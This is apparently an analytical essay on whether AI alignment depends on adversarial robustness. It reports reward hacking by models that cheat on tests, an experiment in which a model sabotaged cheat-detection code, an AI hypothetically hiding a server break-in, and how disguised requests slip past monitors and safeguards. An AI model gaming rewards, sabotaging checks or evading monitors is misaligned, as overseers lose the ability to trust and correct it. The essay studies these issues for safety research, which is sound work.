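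Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then drew several answers at a time from a language model and kept the one that a small reward model liked best. The more answers they drew, the higher the small model's score went. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, roughly following

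$$\text{gain in quality} = d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. Quality peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

Leading models also find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of software tasks and 30.4% of its attempts at another. In the second set, it could read the whole scoring program, which probably explains much of the difference. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that their Claude agents still cheated occasionally. Reward hacking evidently persisted as models improved, though the tasks differ too much to show a trend and most of the scorers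 were ordinary programs rather than learned models.

### Which alignment methods are most exposed

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean rated how likely the main model is to exploit its helper under five families of alignment methods.

| Alignment method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Main model's incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
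| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with repeated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main model's ability to attack the helper depends on how much computation it can spend on the attack and how much it knows about the helper. Its incentive to attack depends mostly on whether training uses the helper's verdict.

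Under scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them to judge alone. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. This help makes the person harder to fool, but it doesn't protect against an answer that fools both the person and the model assisting them. The main model still trains on the verdict, so it has as much incentive to find such an answer as it would with a plain reward model.

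Training a model to imitate people gives it little incentive to fool anything, because it is rewarded for matching a fixed set of demonstrations. The nearest thing to reward hacking is memorising them too closely. The drawback is that imitation limits the model to about human-level performance.

Repeated amplification is meant to overcome that limit. An imitation model splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of itself, a new model is trained to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats. Gleave and McLean rate the incentive to cause failures as low, because the copies have a reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. They rate the ability to cause failures as high, because a model may have more information about its own weaknesses than anyone else does. A bad answer to one small question could also affect every answer that builds on it.

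Auditing tools inspect the main model without training it. But when developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, they still create some pressure toward models that fool the tools. Suppose an audit misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and a developer whose model fails the audit adjusts the training and tries again. If every new version is just as dangerous and the audit's mistakes are independent, there is a 52% chance that one will pass within seven attempts. Gleave and McLean also mention a case from image research where training against a test made the test unreliable. Networks trained to resist small changes to images learned to mask their gradients, so they looked robust to the attack used in training but still failed against adversarial examples made for other networks.

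These ratings are judgements from 2023, not measurements. METR's results match them on one point, since o3 cheated far more often when it could see how the scoring worked. A developer could therefore lower the risk by hiding details of the helper. However, Gleave and McLean warn against relying on secrecy, because people have often fooled models they knew little about.

### Whether human feedback is enough

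The reader to whom Gleave wrote that he "largely" thinks robustness is intractable was Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt disagreed that RLHF needs a robust reward model at all, provided that people keep rating new answers during training. As Gleave restated the argument, it runs as follows:

1. The main model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates.
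2. People see some of those answers and rate them badly.
3. The reward model learns from these ratings and stops making that mistake.
4. The main model finds another weakness, and the process repeats.

Greenblatt accepted most of this but did not think the process had to end in a robust reward model. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main model currently gives, so a fragile reward model only means that more human ratings are needed. Greenblatt added that larger models seem to need fewer ratings to learn the same thing, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce that number further.

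Gleave agreed that in this simple case fragility means that more data is needed, but thought the amount could be enormous. The number of corrections might grow in proportion to the complexity of the task if the reward model generalizes correctly from each one, but exponentially if people have to correct most mistakes one by one. Suppose that an answer can have any combination of 20 misleading features, such as false confidence or invented references. A reward model that learns about each feature separately may need 20 corrections. One that has to be corrected on every combination needs about a million, or about a trillion if there are 40 features.

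The evidence is mixed. KataGo learned to resist the attacks it trained on but kept losing to variations, as Gleave feared. Adversarial training has likewise left image classifiers vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the corrections in RLHF would work better than training designed for robustness. But the attackers in Go practised against a finished program that could no longer learn. In RLHF the finished product is the main model, so a weakness left in the reward model does harm only if training exploits it before people find it. RLHF has also worked well enough for companies to sell products that use it, and Gleave granted that it seemed to get easier with bigger models.

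Gleave expected the trend to break when developers train models to do things that people cannot. RLHF needs little feedback when it brings out abilities that a model already learned from human text, which is mostly what it does now. Teaching an ability that no human has would take far more feedback, and developers who cannot afford enough human ratings would rely on the reward model for longer between corrections. Greenblatt replied that a model may have to be smarter than people to predict their writing very well, in which case bringing out existing abilities could be enough even for superhuman work.

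They also disagreed about how much damage a hacked reward model does. Greenblatt expected it to make the trained model less useful, and expected developers to notice early because even simple models would hack the reward model. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only train it to stay hidden.

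An experiment at Anthropic in late 2025 gives Gleave's worry some support. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. Reward hacking can therefore do more than waste data, although a simple change to the instructions prevented most of the harm. However, the experiment involved flawed tests rather than a fragile reward model, and Anthropic had deliberately taught the model the tricks.

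Greenblatt's argument is convincing where people can recognise a bad answer, see enough of the model's answers to catch problems early, and tolerate some mistakes. Much of the RLHF that companies do today meets these conditions. The argument is less convincing where people cannot judge the model's work. Greenblatt acknowledged that people themselves have to be robust to the model, and they are not robust to it when they cannot judge its work.

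Greenblatt also pointed out that developers can do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method published in 2023, trains the main model directly on people's comparisons of responses. Gleave suspected that this only hides the problem, because the method comes from the same mathematical objective as training with a reward model, and the main model must still predict what people would prefer in cases they never rated.

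### Training methods that tolerate a fallible helper

Fault-tolerant methods limit how much training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The most common one is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

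where π₀ is the starting model. The second expression, the KL divergence, is large when π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never give. (The distance d in Gao's curve is its square root.) The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So if the reward model overrates an answer by 5 points, that answer becomes e^(5/β) times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's answers is gibberish, and the reward model scores gibberish 5 points above everything else. With β = 1, fewer than one answer in six million will be gibberish, but with β = 0.2, almost 99% will be. The penalty works only if it is large compared with the reward model's worst mistake, and nobody knows in advance how large that mistake is.

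A strong penalty also discourages excellent answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty produced no measurable gain in true quality for a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. And if the starting model has bad goals, the penalty helps preserve them.

Quantilizers offer a firmer guarantee. In the simple version that Gleave and McLean describe, the developer draws N answers from a model trained to imitate people and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer must be among the N to be chosen, so this method makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the imitation model alone. If the imitation model gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion draws, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will be catastrophic at most once in a million selections. This bound holds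 however wrong the reward model is, even if an adversary designed it.

This approach sacrifices performance. If answer quality follows a bell curve and the scores are accurate, the best of 1,000 answers is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. That improvement takes a thousand times the computation and weakens the guarantee a thousandfold. A system that answers millions of questions a day could also soon cause a disaster even if the chance per question is one in a million, and the guarantee is worthless if the imitation model wasn't already safe. To save computation, Gleave and McLean suggest training a model to reproduce the selected answers directly, but the new model might make mistakes that the selection would have prevented.

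Gleave proposed a third method in the exchange with Greenblatt. The developer trains the main model for a while, collects human ratings of the result and uses them to correct the reward model. The developer then discards that version of the main model, returns to the last saved one and repeats the stage with the corrected reward model. Training moves on only when people approve of the result. The main model that is kept therefore learns nothing from the reward model's earlier failures, and the reward model only has to avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

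If each stage takes four tries, this method uses about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Gleave also expected it to need many more human ratings, and suggested measuring the slowdown to estimate how much of a handicap fragility is. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit the method would bring beyond better data. MacDiarmid's experiment suggests one, since discarding a model also discards any bad habits it has learned. But the method still relies on people to notice when something has gone wrong.

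### Preventing misuse without reliable refusal

With misuse, the attacker is a person and the harm comes from what the model can do for them. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue that a company should plan for successful jailbreaks because progress on robustness has been slow. They ask how a company that serves its models to customers could still prevent a catastrophe.

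If a model isn't robust, a company can still restrict who uses its dangerous abilities. For example, it can reserve its strongest biology model for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and give everyone else a less capable one. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model used in biology research, alongside controls on how the model behaves. This approach denies the strongest model to legitimate researchers who lack the right credentials. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account can also get around the restriction without a jailbreak.

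Another answer is to monitor customers and ban or report those who seem dangerous. The monitor doesn't have to catch every harmful request, because a serious project usually takes many. In an example from the forum discussion of the proposal, a company can afford to have people review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service, and an attacker needs 100 successful requests. If the monitor picks out just 5% of the harmful requests and its misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that it flags the attacker at least once.

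| Harmful requests the attacker needs | Share the monitor must flag for a 99% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

Greenblatt thought the easiest protections would differ between bioterrorism and cybercrime because models play different roles in them. The table suggests one way they might differ. Large-scale cybercrime would require using a model for a long time, while someone with expert training might need only a few key answers about a weapon. Monitoring is much weaker in the second case. For monitoring to work, the review also has to finish before the attacker does, and someone has to be able to act on it.

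A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that jailbreaking it yields nothing dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

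The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but they removed only a sixth of the ability it had gained over K3. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, which may also have limited the effect of the cuts. Removing knowledge might work better for biological weapons if the danger lies in particular facts and procedures that ordinary users don't need. It is also one of the few precautions that still has an effect after people have downloaded a model, though they could restore the knowledge with further training.

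In a reply under the forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt acknowledged that the proposal covers only models a company serves to customers, and hoped that developers would not release dangerous open models at all. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, the proposal depends heavily on developers withholding the dangerous ones.

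Companies now combine several of these protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", which includes training for alignment, safeguards that block harmful requests, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Outside groups also test the protections against misuse.

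One of these outside tests shows how one layer of safeguards can make up for a failure in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of the model with its separate biology classifiers switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had often refused dangerous requests without such classifiers, but this version rarely did on one of SecureBio's tests. Every version with the full safeguards refused every request on that test, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the model did not refuse. SecureBio would not have found the model's failure if it had tested only the full system. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test without the classifiers.

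### Whether the substitutes need robustness too

Most of these methods still contain a model that someone could fool. A monitor is usually a classifier, and quantilizers and rollback both use a reward model. A critic could therefore object that these methods only move the need for robustness to another component. How serious this objection is depends on what happens when that component fails.

| Method | Learned part that can fail | What limits the harm if it does |
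|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting | Reward model | The starting model's habits, if the penalty is strong enough |
| Best of N answers | Reward model | The rarity of bad answers from the imitation model |
| Rollback and retraining | Reward model | People who reject the result |
| Restricted access | Often none | The difficulty of getting an approved account |
| Account monitoring | Classifier that selects requests for review | Further chances to notice, if the failures are not all alike |
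| Removing knowledge | None that a prompt can fool | The effort of finding or relearning the knowledge |

The objection fails against the best-of-N method, whose guarantee holds for any reward model. It also has little force against access checks and knowledge removal, which have other weaknesses but aren't vulnerable to cleverly worded prompts.

Monitoring needs some robustness, though much less than refusal does. Flagging 5% of harmful requests is a far lower standard than refusing all of them, and attackers who don't learn which requests were flagged cannot easily practise evading the monitor. But the calculation assumed that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each request, and a disguise that hides one request may hide them all. If one attacker in ten has such a disguise, one in ten will escape notice however many requests they make. If a disguise makes harmful requests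 look no more suspicious than ordinary ones, the monitor flags only 0.1% of them, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing all 100 without being flagged.

Combining several helper models has the same problem. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad behaviour would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same things. Gleave and McLean warn that adversarial examples for one model often work on others, and that the main model could combine tricks aimed at different helpers. They recommend very different kinds of checks, such as one that tests behaviour and another that examines the model's internal workings.

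In training, the chain of helpers can end with people as long as they can tell good work from bad. Premise 4 is plausible for that kind of work, though training would take more data and computation and the model would perform less well. It is much less so for work that people cannot judge, because the final judgement then depends on another model. Gleave sketched the most hopeful way this might succeed, in which the helper would imitate human judgement where it could and answer "I don't know" when an input was too hard or looked like an attack. Scalable oversight would then break the difficult cases into easier ones. Gleave thought this would be easier than full robustness but still hard. Tramèr's theorem about image detectors suggests that it may not be much easier, although nobody has shown that the theorem applies to judging text. Even this plan needs a helper that can recognise when another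 model is trying to fool it, which is itself a kind of robustness.

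## Not depending on robustness versus not investing in it

Aidan O'Gara argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) that after ten years of slow progress nobody was on track to solve adversarial robustness, and that more people should therefore work on it. Nine months earlier, Gleave and McLean had looked at much the same record and preferred research on systems that don't need robust models. These positions conflict less than they seem to. A plan that needs robust models is only as good as the chance that they will exist in time, but a research grant is worth making if it achieves more than the same money would elsewhere, which is possible even when full success is unlikely.

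### A worked example

This example uses Gleave and McLean's 20% chance of solving robustness before transformative AI. The other figures are illustrative. Suppose a developer can choose between two plans for aligning an advanced system. The first works 90% of the time with robust models and never without them, so its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The second uses fault-tolerant methods and works 70% of the time with robust models and 50% of the time without them, so its chance of success is (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 54%. The developer should choose the second plan. The first would be better only if the chance of solving robustness in time were above about 71%.

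Now suppose a funder can support either robustness research or better fault-tolerant methods. Let p be the chance of solving robustness in time, and let s₁ and s₀ be the second plan's chances of success with and without robust models. Then

$$\text{chance of success} = p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0$$

Raising p by Δp adds Δp(s₁ − s₀) to the chance of success, while raising s₀ by Δs₀ adds (1 − p)Δs₀. If a robustness grant raises p by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.20 percentage points. If the same money spent on fault-tolerant methods raises s₀ by 0.2 percentage points, it adds 0.16 percentage points. So the robustness grant is slightly better, even though the developer was right not to rely on robustness. The table changes one assumption at a time.

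| Change to the example | Gain from robustness grant | Gain from fault-tolerance grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 points | 0.16 points | Robustness |
| p is 5% instead of 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 | Robustness |
| The robustness grant raises p by half a point | 0.10 | 0.16 | Fault tolerance |
| The fault-tolerance grant raises s₀ by half a point | 0.20 | 0.40 | Fault tolerance |
| s₀ is already 65% | 0.05 | 0.16 | Fault tolerance |

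Lowering p to 5% does not reverse the answer, but each of the other three changes does. In the last row, robustness loses value because the developer can already manage almost as well without it. So premise 4, that alignment can succeed without robust models, matters to the funder as well as the developer.

A low forecast can still count against the grant if it implies that extra work will achieve little. We can check this roughly with Cotton-Barratt's model, in which each doubling of effort, up to some limit, is equally likely to bring success. Suppose that matching all past effort before the deadline would give a 20% chance of a solution. Doing about 7% more work than that would then add one percentage point. If the problem is so hard that matching past effort gives only a 5% chance, the extra work adds a quarter of a point, and the fault-tolerance grant is easily the better choice.

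The result is different if the forecast is low because time is short. With time for only a quarter as much work, the chance of a solution falls to about 6%, but the same extra work now adds about 1.6 percentage points because it comes earlier in the search. This assumes researchers can use the extra money before the deadline, which is often untrue. Even so, expecting transformative AI to arrive before robustness is solved is a weaker reason to stop funding robustness research than thinking the problem is nearly impossible.

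In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research on whether another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. The experts rated eight areas as important but not tractable at that scale, and the survey recommends larger, longer programmes for such areas instead of giving up on them. Monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth for overall promise, which favours at least some robustness research, because a monitor has to be hard to fool.

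The scores are only a rough guide, since three to nine people rated each of the top five areas. O'Brien and colleagues calculated promise by multiplying tractability by importance, which they defined as the benefit of resolving an area's core challenges. A field where progress is easy but a solution is far off could therefore score well even if partial progress were useless. Whether partial progress on robustness is useful has to be assessed separately.

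### Gains short of a solution

Suppose ten people a year get past a company's safeguards with serious intent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If research costing $20 million makes attacks hard enough to stop half of these people, it prevents $50 million of expected damage in the first year, even though the model can still be broken.

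The answer reverses if more than 60% of the people blocked by the safeguards switch to another model that is just as useful to them, because the research then saves less in that year than it cost. This is a serious possibility while open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. O'Gara likewise assumed that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones.

Better robustness can also lower the cost of a plan that doesn't depend on it. O'Gara, debating Greenblatt in the comments on the 2023 post, estimated the cost of having people read every request to a chatbot. If a subscriber sends 300 requests a month and a reviewer paid $5 an hour needs 15 seconds for each, review costs $6.25 a month, almost a third of a $20 subscription. A filter that could reliably clear 99% of requests as safe would cut this to about six cents.

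Greenblatt agreed that more robustness would help considerably but thought monitoring could probably work with models no more robust than those of 2023. Redwood Research called such precautions "considerably easier" than very high levels of robustness. That is a good reason to make plans that work with fragile models, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of making the monitors somewhat harder to fool.

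### How much robustness research the field should do

Greenblatt also doubted that preventing misuse was the best way for many people to do good. Large-scale hacking or propaganda would take so many requests that society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to prevent misuse, so they may do much of this work anyway.

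O'Gara replied that the post was meant to have robustness count as useful safety research, and had not called it the best choice for any particular person. O'Gara expected the field to grow to about 10,000 people later in the decade and worried that its favourite topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could not absorb them all. But O'Gara did not want robustness to make up more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work at the time.

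Both can be right if each additional researcher on a topic adds less than the one before. One person should then choose the topic where they would add most, while a large field should spread out until an additional researcher would add about as much in one topic as in another. O'Gara's argument therefore supports having some people work on robustness, but the 5% to 10% limit is a judgement that doesn't follow from the argument.

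Gleave's position is close to this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a future in which robustness improves gradually and arrives just before transformative AI, and concludes that faster progress would be beneficial but might not be essential. In a talk the following year, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that some approaches might make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks but that the problem was far from solved.

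Gleave and McLean also point out that robustness research could bring transformative AI closer and leave less time for other safety work, because one of the easiest ways to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable in general. They recommend aiming to narrow the gap between a model's average and worst-case performance instead of simply raising the worst case. A funder should subtract this harm from a grant's benefits, and for some projects it could outweigh them.

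Another forum post is more critical of people who dismiss robustness as unsolvable. It argues that an AI system's good values may not matter if someone can trick it into acting badly. It also predicts that different models will share weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same internet text. These are reasons to think robustness is important, but they don't show that more funding would achieve it. One of the concerns the post lists is that no approach treats the cause of the problem.

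Shared weaknesses among safeguards could still make robustness research more valuable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that every alignment technique can fail and ask whether different techniques fail under the same conditions. If several layers of safeguards use models that are vulnerable to the same attacks, making those models more robust would strengthen all of the layers. Adding another layer may be a better use of the money if the layers mostly fail for unrelated reasons.

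### When fragility is useful

A vulnerability can help people test an AI system for hidden misconduct. A commenter on the forum version of Gleave and McLean's essay gave the example of an AI that has secretly broken into a server. If people can jailbreak the AI, they may get it to reveal what it did. The commenter suggested that developers might ideally make AI systems robust to most inputs while keeping a few secret weaknesses.

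Gleave agreed that such weaknesses can be desirable in a main model, though not in helper models. Criminals or misaligned AI systems could also exploit an ordinary weakness, but developers might be able to plant weaknesses that are cryptographically hard for anyone else to find. Gleave also expected that, if robustness is achievable in practice, advanced systems would eventually make themselves robust. Such tests might then be useful only for a short period, when a system was deceptive enough to need them but not yet able to resist them.

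The commenter still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm. But if they are right about the benefits of fragility, it matters which models a grant makes robust. Hardening a main model would remove one way of investigating it, a drawback that doesn't apply to helper models such as reward models and monitors. This adds to the case for prioritizing helper models. Companies also have less immediate commercial reason to protect them than to protect the filters that stop customers from misusing their products.

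### What research funders choose

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, put adversarial machine learning first in its 2025 call for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It marked eight of them as favourites, and four of those eight were in the adversarial group:

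- finding jailbreaks and inputs that cause unintended misbehaviour
- testing whether monitoring and other controls would catch AI systems that tried to sabotage their developers
- planting hidden bad behaviour in models to see whether safety methods find or remove it
- developing alternatives to adversarial training

Open Philanthropy justified the last of these in its call by noting that adversarial training had not produced AI agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. It wanted to fund methods that might succeed, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals during training instead of its inputs. Under Premise 2, a record of failure is a reason to expect low returns from any further work, but Open Philanthropy took it as a reason to fund other methods instead of repeating the same one.

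The call favours some kinds of robustness research over others. In a guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy wrote that, on jailbreaks, it was more interested in misbehaviour that nobody intended than in deliberate attacks. It also wanted examples of AI systems competently pursuing forbidden goals, not making mistakes, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved. That rule would exclude many known failures, since Gleave and McLean observe that most adversarial examples so far look like incompetence. Research on AI systems that trick their human raters, which is close to Gleave and McLean's main concern, was on the list but not among the favourites.

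The call also stated that its list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not meant as an objective ranking of the most important research. Its choices show that an informed funder saw promising projects in this area despite the poor record, but they are not evidence that those projects worked.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has delayed some product launches.

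This policy makes release depend on robust filters, despite the advice not to depend on robustness. The dependence is much safer here because the company can check whether the filters are robust and wait if they aren't. The developer in the worked example didn't have that option. But if the company waits, it loses sales, and competitors may release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The policy protects people only as long as Anthropic is willing to wait despite these drawbacks.

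The pause suggests Anthropic expects that more work will improve its filters by a useful amount, since it would otherwise have little reason to wait for them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers cover much more than robustness, so they don't show how much Anthropic is investing in robustness. They do make filters against misuse less neglected, which lowers the likely value of an outside grant for the same work.

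It is harder to tell how much Anthropic has sacrificed. Amodei called such delays costly, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his earlier claim that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. The announcement covered several decisions, so the rise doesn't show how investors viewed the release pause alone. Criticism from safety researchers also gave the company a reputational reason to act.

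The pause is only weak evidence about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) separates preventing misuse, which depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, from keeping control of a model, which depends on careful training, the ability to see what is happening inside it, and willingness to hold it back. A filter that stops people from getting weapons advice could improve a great deal without making a reward model any harder for another model to exploit.

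Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a race to superintelligence. On this view, even excellent misuse filters would offer little reassurance about more advanced models.

On the same day, Amodei announced a separate decision that relates more closely to alignment. According to Nolan, Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment and partly to make the model harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress by January. A developer would give stronger evidence that its alignment plan depends on robustness if it stopped training because the model had learned to exploit its reward model, or because testers could easily fool the model's monitor.
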